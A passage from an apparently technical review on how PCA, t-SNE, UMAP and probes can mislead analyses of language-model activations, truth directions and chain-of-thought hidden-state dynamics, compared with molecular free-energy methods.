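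The helix is visible in plots of all 15 pairs of the first six principal components, so no single plot shows all of it. In LLaMa the pattern of positions fades in the later pairs, which suggests that the pattern occupies fewer dimensions in that model.

How the activations are processed before plotting affects these pictures, as the choice of coordinates did for peptides. Ning and colleagues scaled the activations to unit length for some plots because the longer vectors of later layers would otherwise have dominated. They also averaged over passages for the PCA plots of attention and MLP outputs. Like the Gaussian filter in the villin analysis, averaging can make overlapping groups look separate, but in this case the separation also appears in plots of individual activations.

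### What carries over from molecules

Ning and colleagues do not compare these plots with free-energy surfaces, and neither do the other studies of activations discussed here. The two are parallel because projection sums over the discarded coordinates, which can merge separate groups in any distribution, whether the points are peptide configurations or model activations.

Projection can also put the densest part of a plot where the full space is nearly empty. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses the bell curve to warn against relying on low-dimensional intuition. In one or two dimensions, most points lie near the centre, but in many dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell around it. With 4,096 independent directions and a standard deviation of one in each, a point is typically 64 units from the centre, give or take 0.7. A plot of any two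 of these directions still shows a round cloud that is densest in the middle.

The main difference from molecules is time. A molecule has to cross the gap between two valleys on a free-energy surface, but the dots in a scatter plot usually come from different texts, and none of them is on its way to another group. A gap is therefore not a barrier, and the plot cannot make transitions look too fast because it contains no transitions. (Models of reasoning over time, which do use the order of activations, are a separate matter.)

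The density of the dots depends on which texts the researcher chose, whereas at equilibrium a molecule's own motion determines how often it visits each configuration. On a surface made by taking minus the logarithm of this density, doubling the number of recipes in the sample would deepen the recipe valley by about ln 2 without any change to the model. A gap may likewise mean only that the sample contains no intermediate texts.

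### Two groups that principal components hide

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and the difference between two groups may lie in another direction. Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first two each follow a bell curve with a variance of 25. On the third, half the activations lie around +1 and half around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group.

The variance of the third coordinate is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, so the total variance is 51.01. The first two components explain 50/51.01, or 98%, of it. A plot of these two components shows one round cloud, and if the dots are coloured by group, the two colours are evenly mixed. But a linear classifier that checks the sign of the third coordinate makes practically no mistakes, because each group's centre is ten standard deviations from the dividing plane.

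A two-dimensional plot may not show the important groups even if it explains a high share of the variance. The model can easily use a third coordinate that the plot leaves out, because the next layer multiplies activations by learned weights and can amplify a small difference along that coordinate.

Methods that use neighbours instead of variance can sometimes find such groups. The two groups here are two units apart. With 10,000 activations, a point near the middle of the cloud has about 380 members of its own group within that distance, so its 30 nearest neighbours would all belong to its own group. With only 100 activations, it has about four, so its 30 nearest neighbours would come from both groups.

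### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange the dots

The most common neighbour-based methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). For each pair of points a distance dᵢⱼ apart, t-SNE calculates how strongly point i counts j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points other than i. The program chooses the width σᵢ so that each point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and scales the result so that all pairs add up to one. For dots a distance eᵢⱼ apart on the page, it uses a different formula, in which the strength is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵢⱼ²). It moves the dots until the two sets of strengths match as closely as possible.

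The second formula falls off slowly with distance, so t-SNE can place moderately distant points far apart. This relieves the crowding that occurs when many dimensions have to fit into two, but it also makes the empty space between groups on the page a poor measure of how far apart they really are. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), a t-SNE setting that temporarily strengthens attraction between neighbours also affects how discrete the clusters look.

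UMAP first builds a weighted network linking each point to its nearest neighbours. It then looks for a two-dimensional layout whose own weighted network differs from the first as little as possible, as *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains. Both methods usually start from random choices or take random steps, so two runs can give different pictures. Their axes have no fixed meaning, unlike those of PCA.

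### Clusters that are weaker than they look

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot with well-separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. This is possible because adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. In the formula for p(j|i), it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels.

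If points are 1 unit apart within each of two groups and 3 units apart across them, adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by only 0.4%. The silhouette score measures separation by subtracting the average distance within a group from the average distance to the nearest other group and dividing by the larger of the two. The score falls from 0.67 to 0.004, but t-SNE has the same solutions for both datasets. Moving every point the same distance along its own new axis produces this shift, and independent noise in thousands of directions has nearly the same effect.

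Bergam and colleagues constructed such an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to distinguish from the original dataset's plot. The distances between points had the same order in both datasets, so every point had the same nearest neighbours. In this case the plot exaggerates clusters that exist in the data, and a reader cannot tell from it how strong they are.

Very small changes to the data can also greatly alter the plots. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% and obtained strikingly different pictures depending on how they made the changes. They designed these changes deliberately, but high-dimensional data are often close to equidistant. In another test, they added a single point at the mean of a dataset made up of two high-dimensional groups. t-SNE had separated the groups before, but with the extra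 point the two clusters disappeared from the plot. A point at the centre is closer to every other point than those points are to one another, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of them all.

A pattern that appears in every run may still be an artifact. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows UMAP producing different artifacts from the same data and settings, which repeated runs would easily reveal. But *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) finds that on some datasets the plots are extremely stable even though they overfit noise.

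Ning and colleagues repeated their UMAP runs, and the separation of attention and MLP outputs appeared every time. PCA shows the same separation, which strengthens the evidence because PCA cannot exaggerate gaps in the way UMAP can. In some of the repeated runs for LLaMa, however, a few distant outliers squeezed all the other dots into a small area. In one run, a full stop after the words "Russian Pancakes" in a cookbook landed almost on top of a set of vertical bars from another text, although their activations were nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, compared with about 0.9 among the bars, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

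### The dispute over the elephant

Biologists have argued at length about these methods, which they use to plot cells by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. The average dissimilarity was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, or fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also fitted UMAP to real cells and then used it to plot uniformly scattered points. The plotted points showed a false structure resembling that of the cells.

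Chari and Pachter's best-known demonstration was a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected that the measures only concern distances. They checked how often a cell's neighbours in each picture belonged to the same type as the cell. This was over 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and under 62% for the elephant and for two principal components. Because the type labels had come from clustering, they repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

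The numbers on the two sides are compatible, because most neighbours in the plots are of the right type even though most are not the true nearest neighbours. Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and that researchers should test any finding in the full data, but they still recommend the plots for forming hypotheses.

The proof by Bergam and colleagues seems to weaken one argument by Lause and colleagues, who found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the two-dimensional pictures than in the full data. They took this to mean that distances in many dimensions are a poor guide. But t-SNE can produce a picture with a high silhouette score from data with hardly any separation, so the higher score is not evidence that the picture is more accurate. This objection doesn't apply to their result for neighbours. For activations, t-SNE and UMAP are therefore reasonable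 for looking for groups that PCA hides, but not for measuring how far apart those groups are.

### One neuron with several meanings

An axis can mislead even when a researcher reads the texts that score highest on it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single numbers (neurons) in the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

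Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or randomly selected ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern along an axis does not show that the axis has a special role in the model.

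Sentences from the four collections lie in separate regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, as both a UMAP plot and a linear classifier showed. A single axis merges these regions by giving similar values to points in several of them. The sentences with the highest values in each collection come from that collection's own region, and they share a theme because sentences with similar content lie close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets.

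That advice still applies to newer methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers still widely use top examples, despite substantial problems. Many researchers now study directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. These small networks describe an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions also depend on the training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one.

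### Four dimensions that fail on new brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested directly whether the discarded dimensions matter. They trained small two-layer models on strings of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket still open. It does this with attention, which compares a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (the key).

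Friedman and colleagues found the main directions of the queries and keys for 1,000 training strings, then ran the model with these vectors projected onto a few of those directions. With four dimensions, the reduced model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the reduced one often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the reduced model would underestimate what the original could do.

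A similar gap appeared in larger models that complete computer code. Reducing one attention head (one of several units that compare positions in parallel) to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java, the language used in training, and to as low as 61% for other languages. This head seems to copy words from earlier in the text, and apparently relies on finer distinctions than the main directions provide.

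As in the three-coordinate example, a direction can carry little variance and still be important. In the bracket models, the missing directions were barely needed on familiar strings, so a test on the same kind of data as the plot would not have revealed their absence.

These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues left larger ones to future work. Sharkey and colleagues cite their work in reporting that dimensionality reduction is no longer the main way to decompose language models. Another reason for this change is that a model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, by using directions that overlap slightly. Sparse autoencoders can find more directions than there are dimensions, which PCA cannot, but they also lose information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, GPT-4 predicted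 text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

### A truth direction that reversed

In the third case, a direction seemed to separate true statements from false ones. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained on activations for affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", failed on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failure with a second dimension. One direction represents truth in general, and the other is sensitive to polarity, pointing from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

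In this invented example, the second coordinate is 1.5 times as large as the first. Both coordinates predict truth for affirmative statements, so a classifier trained only on those statements uses both, and its score is the first coordinate plus 1.5 times the second.

| Statement | General coordinate | Polarity-sensitive coordinate | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1.5 | +3.25 |
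| False, affirmative | −1 | −1.5 | −3.25 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1.5 | +1.25 |

The classifier is right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one. PCA would not help, because its first component is the polarity-sensitive coordinate, which has the larger variance. A plot along that component shows two clean groups, one containing true affirmative and false negated statements, and the other containing false affirmative and true negated statements.

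*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured this reversal in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The measure was the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, with 0.5 being chance. A direction fitted to affirmative statements reached 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. Vicidomini also found the main direction among the differences between paired true and false statements of both polarities. Its cosine similarity was 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

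Bürger and colleagues trained a lie detector on both kinds of statement, and it generalized much better. The version of *Truth is Universal* summarized on the AI Alignment Forum reports 95% accuracy on 52 realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The paper's slides give the detector's accuracy as 93.8%.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, later examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a classifier trained on affirmative statements was almost always wrong on negated ones. In the middle layers, such a classifier worked on both kinds. The polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with 10% for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and after that the general direction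 dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a snapshot of a transition across the model's layers.

Other studies find further dimensions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports three perpendicular directions in Llama-2 that together encode truth and polarity. One separates statements by whether they would be true without the "not", as the polarity-sensitive direction does. Another separates affirmative from negated statements regardless of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds across 16 models that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, so a single axis cannot represent both.

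*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a low-dimensional subspace that separates true statements from false ones across many subjects, including arithmetic and geography, and suggests that models learn it because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. But Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalling facts and failed when the model had to count or calculate in several steps. Their study is better evidence about where a direction stops working because it varied the layer and the difficulty separately. A few dimensions can therefore be enough to separate true from false for simple facts at a well-chosen layer, but not for all kinds of statements.

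### Testing what a plot suggests

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a group or direction they see in a plot is present in the full activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from the full activation. In the three-coordinate example, it would easily separate the hidden groups. But a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 activations, even a random one, so its accuracy is informative only on data that wasn't used to train it.

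Vicidomini, for example, tested the truth direction on pairs of statements that had not been used to choose it, and kept each pair together when splitting the data so that its shared topic could not leak into the test. Vicidomini also estimated how much of the score came from picking the best of 29 layers. When the labels "true" and "false" were randomly swapped within pairs, the best layer still scored 0.588 on average, even though the labels no longer indicated truth. With the real labels, the score for well-known facts was 0.938, higher than in any of the 200 runs with swapped labels.

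How the statements ended also affected the direction. When the last token was the word that made a statement true or false, the direction partly measured which word it was. Ending every statement with a full stop avoided this, because both statements in a pair then had the same last token.

These tests led Vicidomini to abandon a two-dimensional interpretation, in which falsehood seemed to be a rotation in a plane. A score based on the angle was slightly worse than one based on the single axis (0.928 compared with 0.938). The apparent rotation was only a change of sign, since a point on the negative side of an axis has an angle of 180 degrees.

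In a t-SNE plot in *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), activations for high-scoring and low-scoring student essays appeared in different regions. The paper also trained probes on essays about some topics and used them to predict the scores of essays about another. Average agreement with the actual scores was 0.652 for Llama-2 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.597 for the best earlier system. However, Chi and colleagues used the test essays to choose the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads, which they acknowledge rules out a fair comparison with earlier systems. The probe results are still good evidence that activations contain information about essay quality, and much better evidence than the plot.

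A probe also depends on its labels. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measure how far a truth probe's dividing line moves when they change which statements count as "not true". As Sharkey and colleagues stress, probes detect correlations, so a probe may find information in an activation even if the model never uses it.

To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the effect. In the three-coordinate example, the researcher could set the third coordinate to zero and see whether the model's answers change. Allen and colleagues made a similar intervention on the lambda repressor when they strengthened particular contacts to remove a hidden state.

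The conclusions an intervention supports depend on what the researcher measures afterwards. Vicidomini removed the part along the truth direction from the output of certain MLPs. In 17 of 18 cases this made truth easier to read from the activations, while removing a random direction had no effect. This shows that those MLPs interfere with the direction, but not that the model's answers depend on it. Friedman and colleagues did measure the model's predictions. Their four-dimensional version passed on familiar strings and failed only when they changed the brackets, so an intervention needs to be tested on new kinds of input as much as a probe does.

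## Language-model reasoning modelled as motion in a few dimensions

A chain of thought, in which a language model works through a problem in writing before it answers, is closer to a molecular trajectory than the static plots in the previous section are. Each new token produces a new activation, which the studies below call a hidden state, so the hidden states form a sequence in time.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two paths through these numbers. A horizontal path stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the text grows, while a vertical path follows a single token from layer to layer. The horizontal path is the better counterpart to a molecule's motion in a simulation, which follows the same laws throughout. On a vertical path, the rule of motion changes at each step because every layer has its own weights.

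### Drift, noise and switching regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, modelled the horizontal path. They collected about 9,800 chains of thought from eight models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, on tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer). They recorded the final layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next, or roughly four per chain. They left out the smallest steps to reduce jitter.

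Their equation treats the hidden state h like a particle in a liquid:

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW.

The drift μ is the average direction of motion at h, dW is random noise, and B sets the strength of the noise. Z is the regime, a hidden setting that affects both the drift and the noise. It jumps between values, and the probability of each jump depends only on the current value.

In most of these models, a hidden state has at least 2,048 numbers, which makes such an equation hard to fit. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore used PCA and kept 40 components, which carry about half of the variance. They chose 40 as a practical compromise and do not claim that the motion stays within those dimensions.

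To find the regimes, Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted one linear equation that predicts each hidden state from the one before. Its R² was 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The errors formed clusters, and four clusters scored best on statistical criteria that penalize extra clusters. They interpret these as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together. They then removed parts of the full model to see which ones mattered.

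| Model | R² for the next hidden state |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Single linear equation | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, drift independent of position | 0.35 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 0.68 for the full model on new chains, but both figures are well above the single equation's. A model fitted to Llama-2-70B's mathematics chains also predicted that language model's StrategyQA chains fairly well (0.65, compared with 0.73 on mathematics). It did worse on Mistral-7B's mathematics chains (0.48), which means that much of what it had learned was specific to Llama-2-70B.

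These results support using switching between regimes to predict the next hidden state. They are weaker evidence for metastable states, because the regimes are clusters of steps rather than positions. Someone who tosses a coin and walks one block east or west each time takes two kinds of step but has no place where they tend to stay. Carson and Reisizadeh compare their clusters to a double well, but a particle in a double well, observed at short intervals, spends most of its time near two positions and takes mostly small steps of one kind. Leaving out the smallest steps also removes some of the evidence that a hidden state was staying in one place, and chains of about four steps are too short to show that a regime lasts.

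*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) models a chain of thought as spending a long time within a cluster of easy steps and rarely making a hard jump to another cluster. The theory assumes this behaviour, so it can't be evidence that chains of thought behave this way.

The results of Carson and Reisizadeh's second experiment look more like a system with two wells. They inserted misleading prompts into conversations with Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT, and collected about 3,000 chains of some 50 sentences each. After each sentence, they asked the model whether a false claim was true and computed a belief score from the probabilities of the two answers. In most chains, the score stayed near 0 (rejection) or moved sharply towards 1 (acceptance).

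Here 40 components accounted for 87% of the variance. A model with three regimes predicted with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma whether the final score would exceed 0.5. The paper's table lists 68% and 65% for a small recurrent neural network, but its text mentions baselines of up to 78%, so the three-regime model's advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. The experimenters used prompts to push the language model from one group towards the other, so the frequency of the switches is weak evidence of how often it would change its position without such prompts.

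### Seven reasoning states and their energy

*How Hard Does It Think?* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups reasoning steps into seven states and calculates an "energy" for each step. It uses three models, each with three to four billion parameters, and six sets of questions. The grouping method comes from *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which has several of the same authors and uses five states.

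For step t, the method computes

M(t) = H₁ᵀH₁ + H₂ᵀH₂ + … + HₜᵀHₜ,

where Hᵢ is a table of the hidden states of all the tokens in step i. The 64 largest eigenvalues of M(t) describe the step, and k-means sorts the steps into groups. Yu and colleagues found that the groups had typical positions in the chain and that transitions between them were asymmetric. They interpreted the groups as phases such as framing the problem, weighing the options and giving the answer.

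The sum itself could produce this order. Adding another HᵀH never lowers an eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues grow along the chain whatever the model writes. If a chain consists of ten identical steps, for example, the eigenvalues of M(t) are proportional to t, and k-means with five groups puts steps 1 and 2 in the first group, steps 3 and 4 in the second, and so on. The chain then passes through five "states" in a fixed order without going back, even though all its steps are the same.

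This inference from the formula doesn't prove that the groups are meaningless. Real steps differ in content, and Yu and colleagues found recognizable roles when they read the steps in each group. But most chains begin with the question and end with the answer, so even groups based only on step number would seem to have such roles. Describing each step by its own HᵀH, without including earlier steps, would be a fairer test.

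The energy of a step measures how much the relations between its tokens change from layer to layer:

E = Σ (1 − CKA between layer l and layer l + 1).

CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the similarities between all pairs of tokens at one layer with those at another, and equals 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same in both. A high E means the model kept reorganizing the step from layer to layer, which Wei and colleagues interpret as effort.

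Unlike a free energy, E contains no probability. Differences in E therefore don't predict how often a chain visits each state, and E has no barriers from which to estimate a rate. E is also a sum along the vertical path, so it has more terms in deeper models.

Wrong answers tended to have lower energy at certain points, especially in the final steps. To predict wrong answers, Wei and colleagues combined energy statistics with measures of how the chain moved among the states and with the chain's length in tokens. They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 if a method flags every wrong answer and no right ones. On GSM8K, the combination scored 0.53 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, compared with 0.51 for length alone. On StrategyQA, length alone did better (0.58 compared with 0.49). The energy may contain some information about errors, but the improvement over length alone is often small.

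### Changes in the hidden state without a projection

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far the full hidden state moves from one token to the next at each layer, and from one layer to the next at each token. They used neither projection nor clustering. Their score averages the token-to-token distance over the chain and gives the most weight to layers where the layer-to-layer distance is large.

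In models trained to reason at length, correct chains usually had higher scores than incorrect ones, most clearly in mathematics and science. The difference was much smaller for subjects such as history and law, and in models without that training. For Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics problems, the score helped to predict correctness even among chains of similar length. Length could otherwise explain the difference, because models trained to reason at length tend to write less on problems they solve correctly.

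Projection cannot have merged states here, but the score still cannot show how many states there are. It measures distance without direction, so a particle that jitters inside one well can have the same average step as one that travels between wells.

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that the direction of a change in a model's hidden state can matter separately from its size. Barenholtz fitted a straight line to GPT-2's hidden states for three consecutive words, extended it, and measured how far the next word's state fell from it. People read words slightly more slowly when this distance was larger. Once the analysis accounted for the distance, large changes in the hidden state went with slightly faster reading. The experiment concerns ordinary reading, but a study of reasoning that records only the size of each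 change would miss the same distinction.

### A landscape made of answers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, present a tool that draws chains of thought as paths on a map. It doesn't use hidden states. After each thought, it calculates how probable the model finds each answer to a multiple-choice question and converts this into a distance:

d = p^(−1/n),

where p is the probability of the answer and n its number of tokens. A probable answer is close. The tool rescales the distances so that they add up to one, then uses t-SNE to place each state on a plane.

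On these maps, wrong reasoning chains settle near a wrong answer early, while correct chains take longer to settle and reach the right answer near the end. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this difference using the original distances, so it does not depend on t-SNE. Their finding that more accurate models produce straighter paths is less certain, because they measured straightness on the two-dimensional map, where t-SNE distorts distances.

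For yes-or-no questions, each state has only two distances, and they add up to one, so a single number describes it. The states therefore lie on a line before t-SNE spreads them over a plane, and any two-dimensional arrangement of them is an artifact.

The answer distances resemble a protein's fraction of native contacts. They can show when the model begins to favour an answer, but they don't distinguish between different lines of reasoning that favour the same answers to the same degree.

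### Checks from molecular simulation

Researchers who simulate molecules commonly test a reduced description by adding dimensions, comparing predictions at longer lags, and repeating the analysis with a different projection. The studies of reasoning report only parts of these checks.

| Study | More dimensions | Longer lags | Another projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Compared predictions, not regimes | Compared simulated and real chains | Not reported |
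| Wei and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Furuya and Tanimura | Already use all dimensions | No states to test | No projection |
| Zhou and colleagues | Checked trends in the original distances | No transition model to test | Similar maps with two other methods |

Carson and Reisizadeh's model predicted less well with all the dimensions than with 40, but the discarded dimensions may still matter. With all the dimensions, each regime's drift has at least 2,048 × 2,048 coefficients, or about four million, instead of 1,600, so the model can easily overfit. A better test would be to double the number of components and see whether the same sentences stay in the same regimes.

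Their model also assumes that the discarded dimensions hardly affect the drift. Their upper limit on this effect, as a fraction of the drift, is at least as large as the share of the drift that the 40 components miss. They put that share at 0.50, but by their own formula, components that carry half the variance would miss √0.5, or about 0.71. The real effect could still be small, but with either figure the limit is too high to justify the assumption.

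*Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* recommends comparing a model's predicted relaxation times at longer lags with those calculated from the data. A memoryless model of the chain of ten identical steps would fail a similar test. From any of its first four states, the chain has a one-in-two chance of being in the same state one step later. The model therefore predicts a one-in-four chance of being in that state after two steps, but the true chance is zero.

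Carson and Reisizadeh's main chains are too short for much of a test, but their 50-sentence chains about false claims would be long enough. For those, they compared the final belief scores of simulated and real chains and found no significant difference. This is useful evidence about the outcome, but a model can predict that well with the wrong states, as models using a single coordinate did for some proteins.

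Zhou and colleagues come closest to passing the third check, because maps made with UMAP and PaCMAP showed the same early and late convergence. But all three methods start from the same answer distances, so none can recover information missing from those distances.

### Memory, direction and the missing equilibrium

Even if a study passed all three checks, its map would not be a free-energy surface. A chain of thought starts with a question and stops at an answer, so its hidden states don't settle into an equilibrium distribution. A crowded region may simply be one that many chains pass through early.

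The hidden state also has memory before any projection. In a molecular simulation, the positions and velocities of all the atoms are enough to determine what can happen next. Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, points out that in a transformer, the design behind most language models, the final hidden state and the next token are generally not enough to calculate the next hidden state. The calculation also uses data stored from the earlier text. Including all these data in the state would remove the memory, but they grow with every token. Carson and Reisizadeh's equation, in which drift depends only on the present hidden state and regime, is therefore an approximation even in the full space.

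Text also has a direction in time. To measure it, Sagawa takes the ratio of the probability a model gives a text to the probability it gives the same text in reverse. The logarithm of this ratio averages zero for a reversible process. Reversing the order of words mostly measures broken grammar, so Sagawa also reversed the order of whole sentences. In GPT-2 and the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, the ratio tended to be higher for texts describing causes and effects than for texts without a causal order. The experiment measures the irreversibility of the text, not of the model's hidden states, and Sagawa presents it as a first step.

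Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, report contrary evidence. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and asked for another such word. If the process is reversible, the model is as likely to go around any loop of three words in one direction as in the other. The two probabilities agreed within the error bars for 140 sets of three words from GPT-5 Nano.

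The two results are compatible because each request in the word task contained only the current word. Unlike a step in a chain of thought, the next word could not depend on any text before that. Song and colleagues could also test only sets of words for which they had observed the necessary transitions in both directions, which excluded the most one-sided transitions.

The rule used to judge the villin models, that projection can only shorten timescales, is not guaranteed to hold without reversibility. *Machine Learning for Molecular Dynamics on Long Timescales* (2018) explains that the bound on eigenvalues requires a symmetry that irreversible processes lack. Tosses of a fair coin show how the rule can fail. Let the state be the last two tosses. Two more tosses replace both, so every eigenvalue except the trivial one is zero and there is no slow process.

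Suppose an observer records only whether the last two tosses were both heads. The chance that this will be true after the next toss is 1/2 if it is true now and 1/6 if it is not. The eigenvalue is the difference, 1/3, which gives an implied timescale of 0.9 tosses. Projection has created a relaxation time that the full process does not have. The lag test still detects the error, because a memoryless model predicts an eigenvalue of 1/9 after two tosses and the actual eigenvalue is zero.

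*Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data* (2017) provides a replacement bound that uses singular values and doesn't require reversibility. The largest singular value is the highest correlation between any quantity now and any quantity, possibly a different one, after the lag. But singular values cannot be converted into implied timescales, as *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) notes. For the coin, the largest singular value is 1 at a lag of one toss, because the latest toss always becomes the earlier of the two. The timescale formula would convert this to an infinite timescale. Singular values could still help to compare sets of coordinates for hidden states, but a longer implied timescale would not show that one set is more accurate than another.
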